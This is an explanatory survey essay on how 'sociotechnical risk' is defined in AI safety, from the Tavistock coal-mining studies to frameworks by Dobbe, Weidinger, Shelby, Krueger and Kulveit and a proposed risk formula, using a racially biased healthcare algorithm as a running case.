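# Sociotechnical risk in AI safety: how it is defined and which responses count

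## Background: the term, the research communities and the question of scope

A sociotechnical system is a technology together with the people, organisations, rules and incentives that determine what it does in practice. Researchers who call the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) sociotechnical mean that harm can arise from the way an AI system and its surroundings interact, even when the software works as designed. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case in which developers built a machine learning model to allocate care to high-risk patients and used each patient's healthcare costs as a stand-in for how ill they were. Black patients in the United States spend far less on healthcare than others with equivalent conditions, so the model systematically underestimated their needs. The developers missed this even though they had worried about bias,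 and checking only how well the model predicted costs would not have revealed it.

Most researchers would accept that such things happen, but they disagree about whether AI safety should cover them, and whether a law or a decision not to deploy a system is a safety measure in the way that retraining a model is. The word "sociotechnical" adds to the difficulty because it had a fairly specific meaning long before anyone applied it to AI.

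### From coal mines to computers

The term comes from British coal mining. In 1949 the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations, a London research body that studied groups at work, was looking for practices that could raise productivity without much new capital. Coal was then the country's chief source of power, and the newly nationalised industry was struggling. Eric Trist, a founding member of the institute, wrote in *The evolution of socio-technical systems* (1981) that productivity was not keeping pace with mechanisation, absenteeism averaged 20 percent, and men were leaving the mines for factory jobs.

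The new machinery had changed who worked with whom. In the older "hand-got" method, a small team dug coal from a short face and did every job itself. The mechanised "longwall" method spread the men along a far longer face and divided the work among three shifts. The classic account is Trist and Bamforth's *Some social and psychological consequences of the Longwall Method of coal-getting* (1951). *Sociotechnical Systems*, Talking About Organizations' podcast guide to the article, summarises its findings that no team could see the whole job any longer, the men fought among themselves and blamed one another, and management added layers because managers could not observe the entire operation.

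Ken Bamforth, a former miner in training at the institute, also described an alternative at his old colliery in South Yorkshire. Men working a new seam there, the Haighmoor, used mechanised equipment but had formed largely self-managing groups that swapped roles and shifts. Absence was low and accidents were infrequent. Trist concluded that the same technology could support more than one way of organising the work.

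Trist, Higgin and colleagues later quantified this in *Alternative Work Organizations* by comparing two longwall faces in the same seam at neighbouring pits, with the same cutting technology. On the "conventional" face, each group did one task and was paid separately. On the "composite" face, all the men shared one pay packet and rotated through the tasks.

| | Conventional face | Composite face |
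|---|---|---|
| Face workers | 38 | 41 |
| Separately paid groups | 14 | 1 |
| Working time lost to jobs outside the production cycle | 32% | under 1% |
| Shifts missed, all reasons | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Shifts missed because of accidents | 6.8% | 3.2% |
| Production cycles running late | 69% | 5% |
| Output per man per shift | 3.5 tons | 5.3 tons |

Most of the lost time on the conventional face went to work that one group created for another. Cutters paid by the yard left coal behind for the next shift to dig out, and nobody objected much because the clearing-up was also paid.

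The raw output figures overstate the advantage of the composite face, which had thicker coal (26 inches against 21) and better haulage. The researchers therefore measured each face's output against its own estimated potential. The composite face reached 95 percent and the conventional one 67 percent, before any allowance for the latter's poorer haulage. But this was a single pair of faces that differed in both pay system and task rotation, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two. Trist's summary of the Durham studies gives a smaller output gain of 25 percent, with accidents, sickness and absence cut in half. The National Coal Board did not dispute the results, but it did not act on them because it was busy closing uneconomic pits and did not want to disturb a delicate position with the union.

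This work produced the idea of a sociotechnical system. Trist treated every work organisation as a combination of people and equipment, and thought that economic performance and job satisfaction depend on how well the two fit. *People, IT, and Structuration (PIS)* (2026), a review of theories of information systems, uses "joint optimization" for the practical rule that perfecting the technical half at the expense of the social half makes the overall system worse. Trist wanted to study such systems at the level of the work group, the whole organisation and society at large. His colleague Fred Emery, however, proposed reserving the word "sociotechnical" for institutions that depend directly on material equipment for what they produce, which would exclude those whose business is values, norms or the power of interest groups. Writers on AI now tend to use the term more broadly. Kroll and colleagues,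 for example, count cultural beliefs and "political-economic forces" as parts of an AI system.

The idea passed into computing as designers began to ask how a new computer system would change an office. Enid Mumford, who traced this history in *The story of socio-technical design* (2006), had developed her own design method from Tavistock principles. Later theorists found the notion of "fit" too simple because it assumes that technology and social arrangements are separate things that somebody can adjust to each other. They argued that the two continually make each other what they are. This view is common in science and technology studies (STS), the academic field that examines how technologies and societies shape one another. Under the older view, an engineer can study a workplace and adapt an AI model to it, but under the newer one, deciding what counts as the technical part is already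 a social decision.

System safety, an engineering discipline, reached a similarly broad scope through the study of accidents. It developed in the twentieth century as industrial systems became more complex, and it treats safety as a property of the whole system, including management, so an accident can happen even when every component works to specification. Some AI researchers now identify with the discipline. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), the Sociotechnical AI Systems Lab at Delft University of Technology places its own work in the tradition of system safety and control theory, which it applies to public services, energy and healthcare.

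### Harm, hazard and risk

Safety engineers distinguish between hazard, harm and risk, terms that people mix up in ordinary speech. If someone spills water in a room, the wet floor is a hazard, meaning a state of affairs that can lead to harm but has not yet done so. If a visitor slips and breaks a wrist, the broken wrist is the harm. The risk is the likelihood that someone who meets the hazard will be harmed, and people usually also consider how bad the harm would be. HSA's *Hazard and Risk*, guidance from Ireland's workplace safety authority, uses this example to show that risk can change while the hazard stays the same. A barrier across the doorway leaves the water in place but makes a slip very unlikely, whereas mopping removes the hazard itself. CCOHS's *Hazard and Risk*, the Canadian guidance, notes that people often mistakenly call the resulting harm the hazard.

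In the healthcare case, the hazard was the use of cost to measure illness in a country where equally ill people spend different amounts. The harm was that some patients went without care because the model underrated their needs. Having the model predict something other than cost would be a technical repair, but recognizing the need for it took some knowledge of American healthcare.

AI policy does not define "hazard" quite as engineers do. The OECD's proposal *Name it to tame it* uses "AI incident" for an event in which the development or use of an AI system results in actual harm, and "AI hazard" for one that is potentially harmful. A hazard in this sense is an event, whereas for Kroll and colleagues, and for system safety generally, it is a condition of the system that may last for years without any event to report.

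### The communities that use the word

Besides system safety, two larger research communities now describe AI risk as sociotechnical. One is AI safety. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, write that it consolidated in the mid-2010s and first focused on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. It grew out of the writings of Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky on the possibility that a very capable AI could end human existence. The other community is often called AI ethics, or FATE (fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics). It draws on older studies of how algorithms affect people, and it gained momentum when deployed systems began to cause visible, documented harm. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) similarly associates AI safety with robustness, alignment and long-term existential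 risk, and AI ethics with fairness, accountability and immediate social impacts.

An earlier history cuts the field up differently, and explains more of why its parts talk past one another. Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021), in *AI Development for the Public Interest*, argued that each of three technical subfields had organised itself around the danger it most feared. AI Safety formed around extinction, Fair Machine Learning around inequality, and Human-in-the-Loop Autonomy around accidents. (The last name is their own label for research on robots, automated vehicles and networks such as power grids that must cope with human behaviour.)

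Fear of extinction led AI Safety researchers to forecast what future systems could do and to work on value alignment, which concerns whether the objective that designers program into a machine matches what people want. Some used mathematics from game theory to treat this as an inference problem, in which the machine works out a person's goals from their behaviour.

Fair Machine Learning began as a response to injustice in systems that sort people, such as those used when courts decide who stays in jail before trial. Its researchers defined fairness mathematically. One definition requires similar treatment for similar people, while another requires equal acceptance rates or equal error rates across groups. Some of these criteria cannot all be met at once, so choosing between them is a moral judgement that cannot be made mathematically.

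In Human-in-the-Loop Autonomy, an accident meant a physical mishap. An automated car changing lanes might plan around what nearby drivers will probably do, with a separate safety rule that takes over when they do something else. In such calculations, the human is largely a source of uncertainty. System safety has the same background in control theory and aerospace, but it counts the company's managers and the regulator as part of the system, as well as the driver in the next lane.

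Andrus and colleagues complained that each subfield had turned its danger into a problem its own tools could handle, and had then mistaken that problem for the social one. They borrowed a list of "abstraction traps" from an earlier paper by Andrew Selbst, danah boyd and others. Researchers fall into the framing trap when they leave part of the relevant system out of the model, and into the solutionism trap when they assume that a technical answer must exist. Another trap is treating a loan decision like a decision about pretrial detention, since banks and criminal courts differ in ways a shared fairness formula does not capture. Andrus and colleagues judged Fair Machine Learning the most open of the three subfields to outside criticism, and noted that its researchers were willing to discuss cases where no technical intervention is desirable, such as police use of facial recognition.

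This account is an interpretation written to support a proposal for training graduate students, not a count of publications. The paper describes its third subfield as the more speculative grouping. It also covers AI Safety as it was in 2021, when the field had no independent conference and, by the paper's account, hardly studied social questions beyond catastrophes that threatened human survival. By 2026 Bo and colleagues could recruit survey participants at the annual conference of the International Association for Safe & Ethical AI, where technical safety researchers meet people from ethics and governance. They report that AI safety has widened, partly in response to its critics, to include technical work on governance and some system safety.

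### Why the boundary matters

The definition of "AI safety" matters partly because it affects which research gets funded. Andrus and colleagues noted that AI Safety had already attracted philanthropic organisations dedicated to long-term existential risk, along with leaders of the AI industry. Anyone who sets aside funds for "AI safety" needs a rule for which proposals qualify, and a study of how a benefits office uses a model would qualify under some definitions but not others. Chen and Metcalf, in *Answering Three Sociotechnical Questions*, a short guide for policymakers, want research funding to cover the economic, environmental, social and political effects of AI.

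The boundary also affects whom governments consult. Andrus and colleagues argued that because the subfields used "sociotechnical" inconsistently, it was hard to say what makes someone an AI expert or who is responsible when a system fails. According to Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024), the US National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee warned that "a narrow view of AI safety" gives an incomplete picture of whether systems are safe, and recommended that the government's AI Safety Institute treat the field as an expansive one. Data & Society, a research institute, has a stake in this question because it argues that governments should hire more social scientists, but the committee's advice is harder to attribute to that interest.

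Bo and colleagues observe that published work on AI safety and ethics uses fixed test sets and simulated users far more often than studies with human participants, which are rare. They point to a precedent in explainable AI, research on making a model's reasoning visible to the people who use it. Researchers there built technical methods on the assumption that explanations would help people work with AI. When others tested this assumption with people, they found that explanations could lead users to rely too much on the system and make worse decisions. Researchers who treat users as outside the scope of their field can miss such effects for some time.

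A sociotechnical definition can exclude some risks while adding others. Kroll and colleagues include procurement, office culture and incentives in their account of an AI system, but they refuse to treat hypothetical future inventions as a source of risk because they think discussing them draws attention away from the systems people use now. Someone whose main worry is extinction would find this definition narrower than the one it replaces, despite the organisational factors it adds.

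Which responses count as AI safety also depends on how broadly the system is defined. Chen and Metcalf recommend prohibiting AI in areas such as decisions about public benefits, however accurate it is, and giving workers more say over the technology their employers introduce. On a model-level view of safety, which covers only the AI model, these are matters of politics or labour law, but they look much more like safety measures if the system includes the benefits office and the employer.

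The dispute is about three questions. What makes a risk sociotechnical, given that every technology has owners and users? Which harms belong to AI safety, and which should be left to other fields? Do only changes to a model count as safety measures, or do workplace rules, laws and decisions not to deploy a system also count?

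## Theoretical papers: rival definitions of sociotechnical risk

Calling a risk sociotechnical is not very informative unless the analyst also specifies which people and institutions the analysis includes. The system boundary separates what the analyst examines and may change from what they take as given. Writers on AI have drawn this boundary in at least five ways, but they agree that it should include more than the model. One of the fullest arguments for this came from research on fairness.

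### Why a boundary around the model misleads

Computer scientists manage complexity by abstraction, so they treat a piece of software as a box with inputs and outputs and ignore whatever lies outside. This works for a program that sorts a list. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argued in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* that it fails for fairness, because fairness concerns what happens to people, and most of that lies outside the box. They described five "abstraction traps", a list that Andrus and colleagues later borrowed from.

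A court could fall into the framing trap by leaving the judge out of the analysis. Suppose a model scores defendants on how likely they are to reoffend, and its error rates are the same for every racial group. A judge still reads the score and decides whether to detain the defendant. If judges act on a high score more readily for some defendants than for others, detention is unequal even though the model passed its fairness test. Only a study of judges would show this.

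Treating a loan decision like one about pretrial detention is an example of the portability trap, which comes from the habit of writing code for reuse. Kroll and colleagues describe a parallel case in aviation, which they use to illustrate business pressure. Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem's good record on a military tanker was sufficient evidence for using it on the 737 MAX-8. The MAX-8 version differed in important ways that pilots did not know about, and fatal accidents followed.

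The formalism trap is treating a formula as the whole meaning of a social idea. For example, a rejected job applicant may object that nobody would hear an appeal, and error rates don't measure that problem. The ripple effect trap is forgetting that a new tool changes the place it enters. Judges who receive a reoffending score might start giving more weight to predicted danger and less to rehabilitation, which changes what the court is trying to do. The fifth trap, solutionism, is assuming that a technical answer exists.

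These traps help a researcher notice that a boundary is too narrow, but they give no rule for how wide it should be. Judges apply laws that legislatures wrote, and legislatures answer to voters, so an analyst who follows every connection will end up studying the whole country. The five definitions are easier to compare if we read each as a rule for where to set the boundary.

### System safety

In system safety, the analyst first lists unacceptable losses, such as deaths, and then examines as much of the system's development, operation and management as necessary to find how those losses could occur. Most AI writers who take this view rely on Nancy Leveson, an engineer whose textbooks shaped the discipline. Her central claim is that safety is an emergent property, meaning that it arises from how the parts of a system interact, so accidents can happen even when no component fails.

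Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology applied this to AI in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, his response to the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, a survey of the science by 96 experts. He mainly objects that people mistake reliability for safety. A component is reliable if it does what its specification requires, and engineers can test that on a model alone. Safety also depends on who uses the model and where. An accurate facial recognition system is reliable, but its accuracy makes it dangerous in the hands of someone who wants to marginalise a group. Conversely, weather forecasting models are sometimes wrong, but pilots can still fly safely because live measurements can correct the forecast and they train for sudden changes.

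Dobbe traces the confusion to two definitions in the experts' glossary. The glossary defines a system as one or more AI models combined with parts such as user interfaces or content filters, which leaves out the user, and safety as the avoidance of harmful outputs. People who work within those definitions can improve the model, the filter or the interface, but they never consider bans, operator training or work protocols, because these fall outside the system. Since safety requirements only make sense for a particular use, Dobbe thinks that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms and that people should build something simpler for many safety-critical jobs.

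That last step seems to go further than the argument supports. A company has to decide whether to release a general-purpose model before anybody knows most of its uses, so advice to study the context is not much help at that point. Some findings also matter in nearly any context, such as that a model will give working instructions for a weapon to anyone who asks. Dobbe partly allows for this when he writes that people may come to judge some outputs fundamentally unsafe. Tests can still reveal a hazard, even though his argument establishes that good results cannot show a model to be safe.

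Kroll and colleagues use the Chernobyl disaster to support the claim about components. They write that investigators found no specific component failure and that the operators insisted they had followed procedure. But Kroll and colleagues also blame design flaws that the Soviet nuclear industry ignored in its haste to build. So "no component failed" here means only that the parts did what their designers had specified, even though some of the specifications were bad.

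The stopping rule in system safety depends on which losses are listed, so it is less neutral than it looks. An airline and its regulator will readily agree that a crash is a loss, but a hospital, an insurer and a patient may well disagree about whether unequal access to a treatment programme is one. The method gives them no way to resolve that disagreement.

### Layers of evaluation

Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, also draw on Leveson, but they keep the model at the centre. To judge whether a generative system (one that produces text, images, audio or video) is safe, they propose three layers of evaluation, each of which adds context.

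The capability layer covers the model and its technical components, including how often the model makes factual errors and whether its training data contain private information. The human interaction layer covers what happens to people who use the system, including whether it works for them and whether they come to trust it too much. The systemic impact layer covers effects on society, the economy and the natural environment, some of which appear only once very many people use the system.

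For example, a capability test measures how often a model produces false information. Whether people believe it depends on who they are and on whether the product labels its output as synthetic, so researchers have to run studies with people. Damage to public knowledge also depends on fact-checkers and other trusted institutions, so a model that is fairly harmless in one country could be harmful in another.

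Weidinger and colleagues say that the boundaries between layers are gradual. For example, adversarial testers try to make a model misbehave, which tells researchers about its capabilities. If the researchers also record how hard this was, they learn how easily an ill-intentioned user could do the same. Later layers also influence earlier ones, because the opinions of the people who label training data affect the model.

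A footnote in Weidinger and colleagues' paper defines an AI system as a trained model, which may have been adapted further and may include filters on its inputs and outputs. This is close to the definition that Dobbe criticizes in the experts' glossary. Yet the paper also studies users and labour markets, so defining "system" narrowly does not by itself force a narrow analysis.

The layered framework mostly omits the developer. None of its layers covers a company's deadlines or who inside it can veto a release, which Kroll and colleagues count among the main sources of danger. The paper leaves organisational governance to broader safety audits. The framework's thirteen authors all worked at Google DeepMind, itself an AI developer.

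Another difficulty, which Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge, is that developers may not know a system's direct impacts until after they deploy it. Before then, evaluators must rely on forecasts and comparisons with similar technologies, which are weak evidence for holding back a product.

### Kinds of harm

Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, start instead with the people harmed. They define harms as "adverse lived experiences resulting from a system's deployment and operation in the world", and hold that these come from the interplay of technical components and power in society. They gathered 172 papers and frameworks through a computing database, citations and their own networks, and sorted the harms they found into five kinds.

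| Kind of harm | What happens | An example from the review |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | Outputs repeat unjust beliefs about a social group | A search for "unprofessional hairstyles" disproportionately returns pictures of Black women |
| Allocative | A system withholds opportunities or resources from a marginalised group | Tools that screen for child maltreatment amplify existing bias against poor parents |
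| Quality of service | A system works less well for some groups | Speech recognition has a word error rate of 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers |
| Interpersonal | Technology damages relations between people, or a person's sense of control | A woman finds that someone else has been connecting to her car through its app |
| Societal | Many uses add up to damage to institutions, culture or the environment | Bots give the illusion of mass support and spread propaganda |

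The boundary here is not fixed, because the analyst follows a harm wherever it goes. For environmental harm, that can mean the whole life of a device, from mining to disposal. The categories of harm also overlap. About 80 percent of the sources described more than one, and Shelby and colleagues warn readers not to treat the categories as fully separate.

The scheme is more useful for identifying who is harmed, and how, than for explaining why. Shelby and colleagues designed it this way because they find that other lists, which sort problems by how a system fails, give little help in anticipating who will be harmed.

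It is harder to say how far the five kinds reflect the harms that occur and how far they reflect the search. "Allocative harm" and "representational harm" were among the search terms, chosen because machine learning researchers already used them widely, so those two were likely to turn up. The paper also acknowledges that it relied mainly on scholarly literature with a mostly Eurocentric outlook. None of its headings names human extinction. Because the paper defines harm as something people have lived through, it covers a dangerous arrangement that has not yet hurt anyone only if a reader can extrapolate from past cases.

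Shelby and colleagues conclude that because sociotechnical harms are partly technical and partly social, technical fixes alone cannot remedy them, and social and cultural change is also necessary. This conclusion follows fairly directly from their definition of the harms. They did not compare how well different remedies worked.

### Structural risk

Harm can also arise when nobody misuses a system and nothing malfunctions. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) introduced the term "structural" for such risks in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. Analysts had mostly sorted AI risks into deliberate misuse and accidental failure. The version of the article from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, gives nuclear deterrence as an example that fits neither category. If AI made it easier to find an enemy's hidden submarines, each side might feel pressure to strike first, even if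 every machine worked properly and neither government wanted a war. A structural analyst therefore looks at incentives, asking, for instance, whether a technology makes competition seem winner-take-all or lets somebody gain privately at the public's expense.

*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later forum post, accepts that the category overlaps with misuse and accident, and that limiting it to risks where structural causes are "especially important" would leave its boundaries vague. Others worry about what the word "structural" implies about blame. In the comments on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post by the machine learning researcher David Krueger, Rohin Shah observed that "structural" suggests no particular person or organisation was in the wrong, whereas people call the 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing.

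Krueger put the argument in economic terms in his talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*. Safety from extinction is a common good, so whoever pays for it gets only a small share of the benefit. He imagines a system that earns its owner a billion dollars and has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody. With roughly eight billion people alive, that is an expected 8,000 deaths. The owner personally faces only a one-in-a-million risk of death, which people routinely accept for much less. One such system would almost certainly do no harm, but if owners launched a million of them and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 63 percent.

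The probability in this example is invented, and nobody knows the figure for any real system. But the mismatch between private gain and public risk does not depend on the exact number. Liability, a standard remedy for harm to other people, would also fail if a disaster killed everyone, because no one would survive to bring a claim.

Krueger argues that aligned AI would not solve this. If everyone suddenly became a thousand times cleverer, many people would start exploiting flaws in laws and norms that they currently aren't clever enough to exploit, and AI that faithfully serves its users could have much the same effect. AI that faithfully serves its developer would instead concentrate power. Partial progress on alignment might even make things worse, a problem he calls the "ditch of danger". A badly aligned system is useless, so nobody deploys it, but a somewhat better aligned one is profitable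 well before it is trustworthy.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which Krueger co-wrote, extends this reasoning to whole societies. It applies "alignment" to institutions as well as AI, to mean how far the economy, culture and the state give people what they want. People keep these institutions roughly aligned partly through deliberate acts such as voting, striking and boycotting. Less obviously, the institutions also stay aligned because they need people. Labour has received about 60 percent of American national output for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for around 70 percent of that output. Governments need taxpayers, and they need soldiers and police, who might refuse an order.

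If AI can do this work more cheaply, competition will push firms and governments to use it, which will weaken both kinds of influence. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on oil or similar revenues and depend less on their citizens. They also expect that attempts to protect people in one area could expose them in another. For example, a government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, which would solve the economic problem but leave citizens dependent on a state that no longer needed them.

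In the milder outcome, people stay wealthy but lose their influence. At the extreme, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Either could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its operator asked, so testing each model separately would reveal no fault.

This argument rests on incentives and historical analogy and includes no measurements of its own. The rentier comparison has exceptions. Norway has earned large oil revenues for decades and remains a democracy, which suggests that institutions already in place can survive. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. That assumption may be wrong, because AI development needs power grids, chip factories and paying customers, so serious disruption in society could slow it.

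The structural view draws the boundary around whatever shapes the incentives of the people involved, which for Kulveit and colleagues means nearly all of civilisation. They propose responses such as measuring how much influence people retain and strengthening human control over institutions, but they say that no one has a concrete, plausible plan. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly concludes that much of the work of managing gradual loss of control would have to happen downstream of the technology, in how society absorbs AI and whether people can still meet their basic needs.

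### A formula for risk

Engineers who have to compare two designs for a plant want risk in a form they can calculate. A standard starting point is the definition that Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick published in 1981, which Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *The Missing Variable*, write as:

$$R = \{\langle s_i, f_i, c_i \rangle\}_{i=1}^{n}$$

Each triplet describes one way things could go wrong: the scenario (*s*), its likelihood (*f*) and its consequences (*c*). For a wet floor, one triplet might contain a visitor slipping, a one-in-a-hundred chance of that on any day, and a broken wrist. Risk is the whole list of triplets. An analyst can reduce the list to a single number by multiplying each likelihood by a score for its consequences and adding the results, but then many bruises may count for as much as one death.

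Flehmig and colleagues, engineers at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, looked through standards, textbooks and papers on risk assessment. They found no formula with an explicit term for how well an AI system, its operators and their organisation fit together. One AI safety textbook, by Dan Hendrycks, came closer by multiplying the probability and severity of each event by people's exposure and vulnerability to it. Their own proposal is a variable for "socio-technical alignment", or *STA*:

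$$R = STA \times \{\langle s_i, f_i, c_i \rangle\}_{i=1}^{n}$$

*STA* is greater than 0 and at most 2. A value below 1 means the parts fit together well and reduce the risk, 1 means no effect, and a value above 1 means a poor fit increases the risk. Analysts would estimate it from three proxies: how openly the AI system or its developers explain its task and limits, how competent the operators are and how much they trust the system, and how good the organisation's training and safety culture are.

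The test case is the fuelling of ships with liquid hydrogen. An AI system predicts whether escaping gas will exceed its flammability limit in 200 seconds, so that control-room staff can act before an automatic emergency shutdown. A more cautious design also monitors the AI and checks its input data. These safeguards reduce missed warnings, so the risk falls under the traditional formula. Flehmig and colleagues point out that they also complicate the staff's job. If nobody has explained the monitor properly, or it contradicts the AI, staff may respond badly to a warning and the risk could rise.

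This warning is sensible, but it is unclear what the variable adds. A hesitant operator changes the likelihood that someone acts in time, and the triplets already include that likelihood. Flehmig and colleagues agree that the traditional formula can capture such factors implicitly, and worry that analysts will then neglect them. But an analyst who lowers the likelihood of a good response and also multiplies by *STA* counts the same weakness twice.

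The arithmetic has problems too. Flehmig and colleagues say that the multiplication sign stands for "interaction", but multiplying a list of scenarios by a number requires deciding which entries change. If *STA* scales the likelihoods, a scenario with a 60 percent chance and an *STA* of 2 comes out at 120 percent. The range is also lopsided, since excellent alignment can reduce a risk almost to zero while the worst possible alignment can only double it.

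There is also no rule yet for combining the proxies. Flehmig and colleagues require all three to be good before *STA* falls below 1. A simple average would break that requirement, because scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 average about 0.83 even though the third is bad. Taking the worst of the three scores would satisfy it, but improving the other two would then not lower *STA*.

So no one can measure *STA* at present. The hydrogen study assigns it no values. Flehmig and colleagues say that they do not know how to weight the dimensions, that suitable data may be unavailable, and that assessors need expertise in the field. They also say that the example is not a formal validation. An engineer may still use the variable as a reminder to ask about training and culture, but a regulator could not use it to choose between two designs. *STA* is also narrower than Flehmig and colleagues' own definition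 of a sociotechnical system, which includes the external environment, because none of the three proxies covers that environment.

### The healthcare algorithm under each definition

The algorithm that used patients' healthcare costs to judge how ill they were is a good common test case because outsiders studied it in unusual detail. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the scores and health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital used the scores to select people for a programme of extra care, and anyone above the 97th percentile qualified automatically.

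At that cutoff, Black patients had 26.3 percent more chronic illnesses than white patients (4.8 against 3.8). The algorithm did its assigned task reasonably well, since Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. But Black patients' costs were $1,801 a year lower than those of white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. When Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a selection that removed this gap, the Black share of patients who qualified automatically rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

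Kroll and colleagues are the only theorists who discuss the case at any length, and they class it as poor risk perception. The other rows of the table apply each definition's own terms to the case.

| Definition | Fault | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| System safety | The organisation set a cost target and failed to see the hazard in it | Treat untreated illness as a loss, question the target before use, and monitor who gets care |
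| Layers of evaluation | A test of cost prediction covers capability only | Compare scores with illness by race, study how doctors use the scores, and measure effects on care |
| Kinds of harm | Black patients lost access to a resource, which is an allocative harm | Offer places to the patients whom the scores missed, and reduce unequal access to healthcare |
| Structural risk | Those who pay for care gain from predicting spending, while patients bear the cost of a bad proxy | Change payment incentives, or the conditions under which hospitals buy such tools |
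| Formula | The likelihood that a sick patient misses out is higher than the developers assumed | Re-estimate the likelihoods, and improve disclosure, staff training and safety culture |

Obermeyer and colleagues tried a technical fix, working with the manufacturer to build a version of the model that predicted a combination of health and cost. On a national dataset, this version reduced the excess of chronic illness among Black patients at a given score by 84 percent. The result counts against the view that sociotechnical harms barely respond to technical fixes. The case also counts against a model-level view, because the researchers had to look beyond the model to find the fault, although they could then fix most of it by changing what the model predicted.

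The new version is still trained on medical records, which contain fewer diagnoses for people who rarely see a doctor. The programme still has too few places, and the reasons equally ill people receive different amounts of care haven't changed. Someone who defines sociotechnical risk by kinds of harm or by structure would count these as problems still to be solved, whereas a developer could reasonably regard the work as largely done.

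This case shows why evaluation at the human interaction layer is useful. Doctors could refer patients whose scores were too low for automatic entry, but Obermeyer and colleagues found that doctors corrected only a small part of the algorithm's error, much less than changing what the algorithm was trained to predict would.

*STA* is a single multiplier for the whole system, so it raises or lowers the risk to Black and white patients by the same proportion and cannot show the gap between them. The triplets could show the gap if the analyst wrote separate scenarios for each group, but someone would first have to suspect that race mattered.

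### Agreements and conflicts

Under all five definitions, a model passing its tests does not show that the system is safe. Technical work still has a purpose under each of them. Kroll and colleagues say good components are necessary, and Weidinger and colleagues call capability evaluation critical but insufficient on its own.

The sharpest disagreement over method is whether analysts can add social factors to an existing technical analysis. Weidinger and colleagues add layers around a model, and Flehmig and colleagues add a variable to an equation. Dobbe wants analysts to integrate technical and social factors from the start, and he criticises the drafting of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI because it assigned them to separate working groups. The hydrogen example gives him some support, because its interesting effects come from operators reacting to a safeguard,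 and a separate score for the operators would not predict those effects. However, a laboratory can use layers to decide what to test next, and advice to consider everything together does not help with that decision.

The definitions also assign responsibility differently. Dobbe thinks that once developers can foresee a malfunction, they should not leave ordinary users to catch it, and Weidinger and colleagues say that developers can often still control interactions between the layers. Krueger argues that a developer who spends more on safety bears the cost while everybody else shares the benefit, so appeals to individual companies will achieve little without rules that bind their competitors. These accounts can all be true of the same system, but the first two lead to requests to companies, and Krueger's leads to requests to governments.

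Some of the definitions are hard to reconcile. Kroll and colleagues reject hypothetical future inventions as a source of risk, while Kulveit and colleagues are concerned almost entirely with AI more capable than any that existed when they wrote. Kroll and colleagues would say that this leaves out the most important part of the system, the organisation running today's software. Kulveit and colleagues would say that the most important part is the society that may come to depend on future software, and that Kroll and colleagues leave it out. No definition of "sociotechnical" settles whether AI safety should cover both.

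## Arguments over how wide AI safety should be

The word "sociotechnical" can describe both a study of a hospital's purchasing rules and a theory about the end of civilisation, so researchers have had to argue separately about which of these belongs to AI safety. The argument became more public in 2023, when governments began to spend heavily on the field. In the *Science* editorial *AI safety on whose terms?*, Lazar and Nelson (2023) observed that the United Kingdom had just put £100 million into a "Foundation Model Taskforce". Meanwhile, major AI companies were reportedly funding safety research but cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from their existing products.

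### The case for a wide field

Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, argued that the technical agenda then dominant in AI safety could not answer the critical questions. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) quotes their claim that when nobody restrains digital technology, people who seek power or profit use it in ways that damage democracy, social justice and human rights. AI safety would therefore have to protect those values too.

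This argument combines a claim about harms with a claim about methods, and a reader can accept one without the other. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who writes for an audience worried about misaligned AI, makes only the claim about methods. In *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, Critch (2024) argued that researchers in every technical field, including alignment, must still think about corporate ethics, geopolitics and how other people will apply their work. Someone could agree and still care only about extinction. Lazar does not want to replace technical research. After a workshop he helped to organise, Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society reported his view that the best hope is to combine deep technical work with an understanding of incentives and power.

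Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, defend a broad definition of the field at greater length. Under their "Safety Conception", a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. The severity of the harm and the research method make no difference.

Many researchers would say they already agree. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply with a distinction from the philosopher Sally Haslanger. A group's manifest concept is the one its members believe they apply, and its operative concept is the one that determines how they classify things. If a library describes itself as open to everyone but issues cards only to local residents, its manifest concept of "the public" includes everyone, but its operative concept includes only those residents. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think AI safety is similar,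 since researchers profess to care about harm in general but often treat work on bias, privacy or misinformation as marginal.

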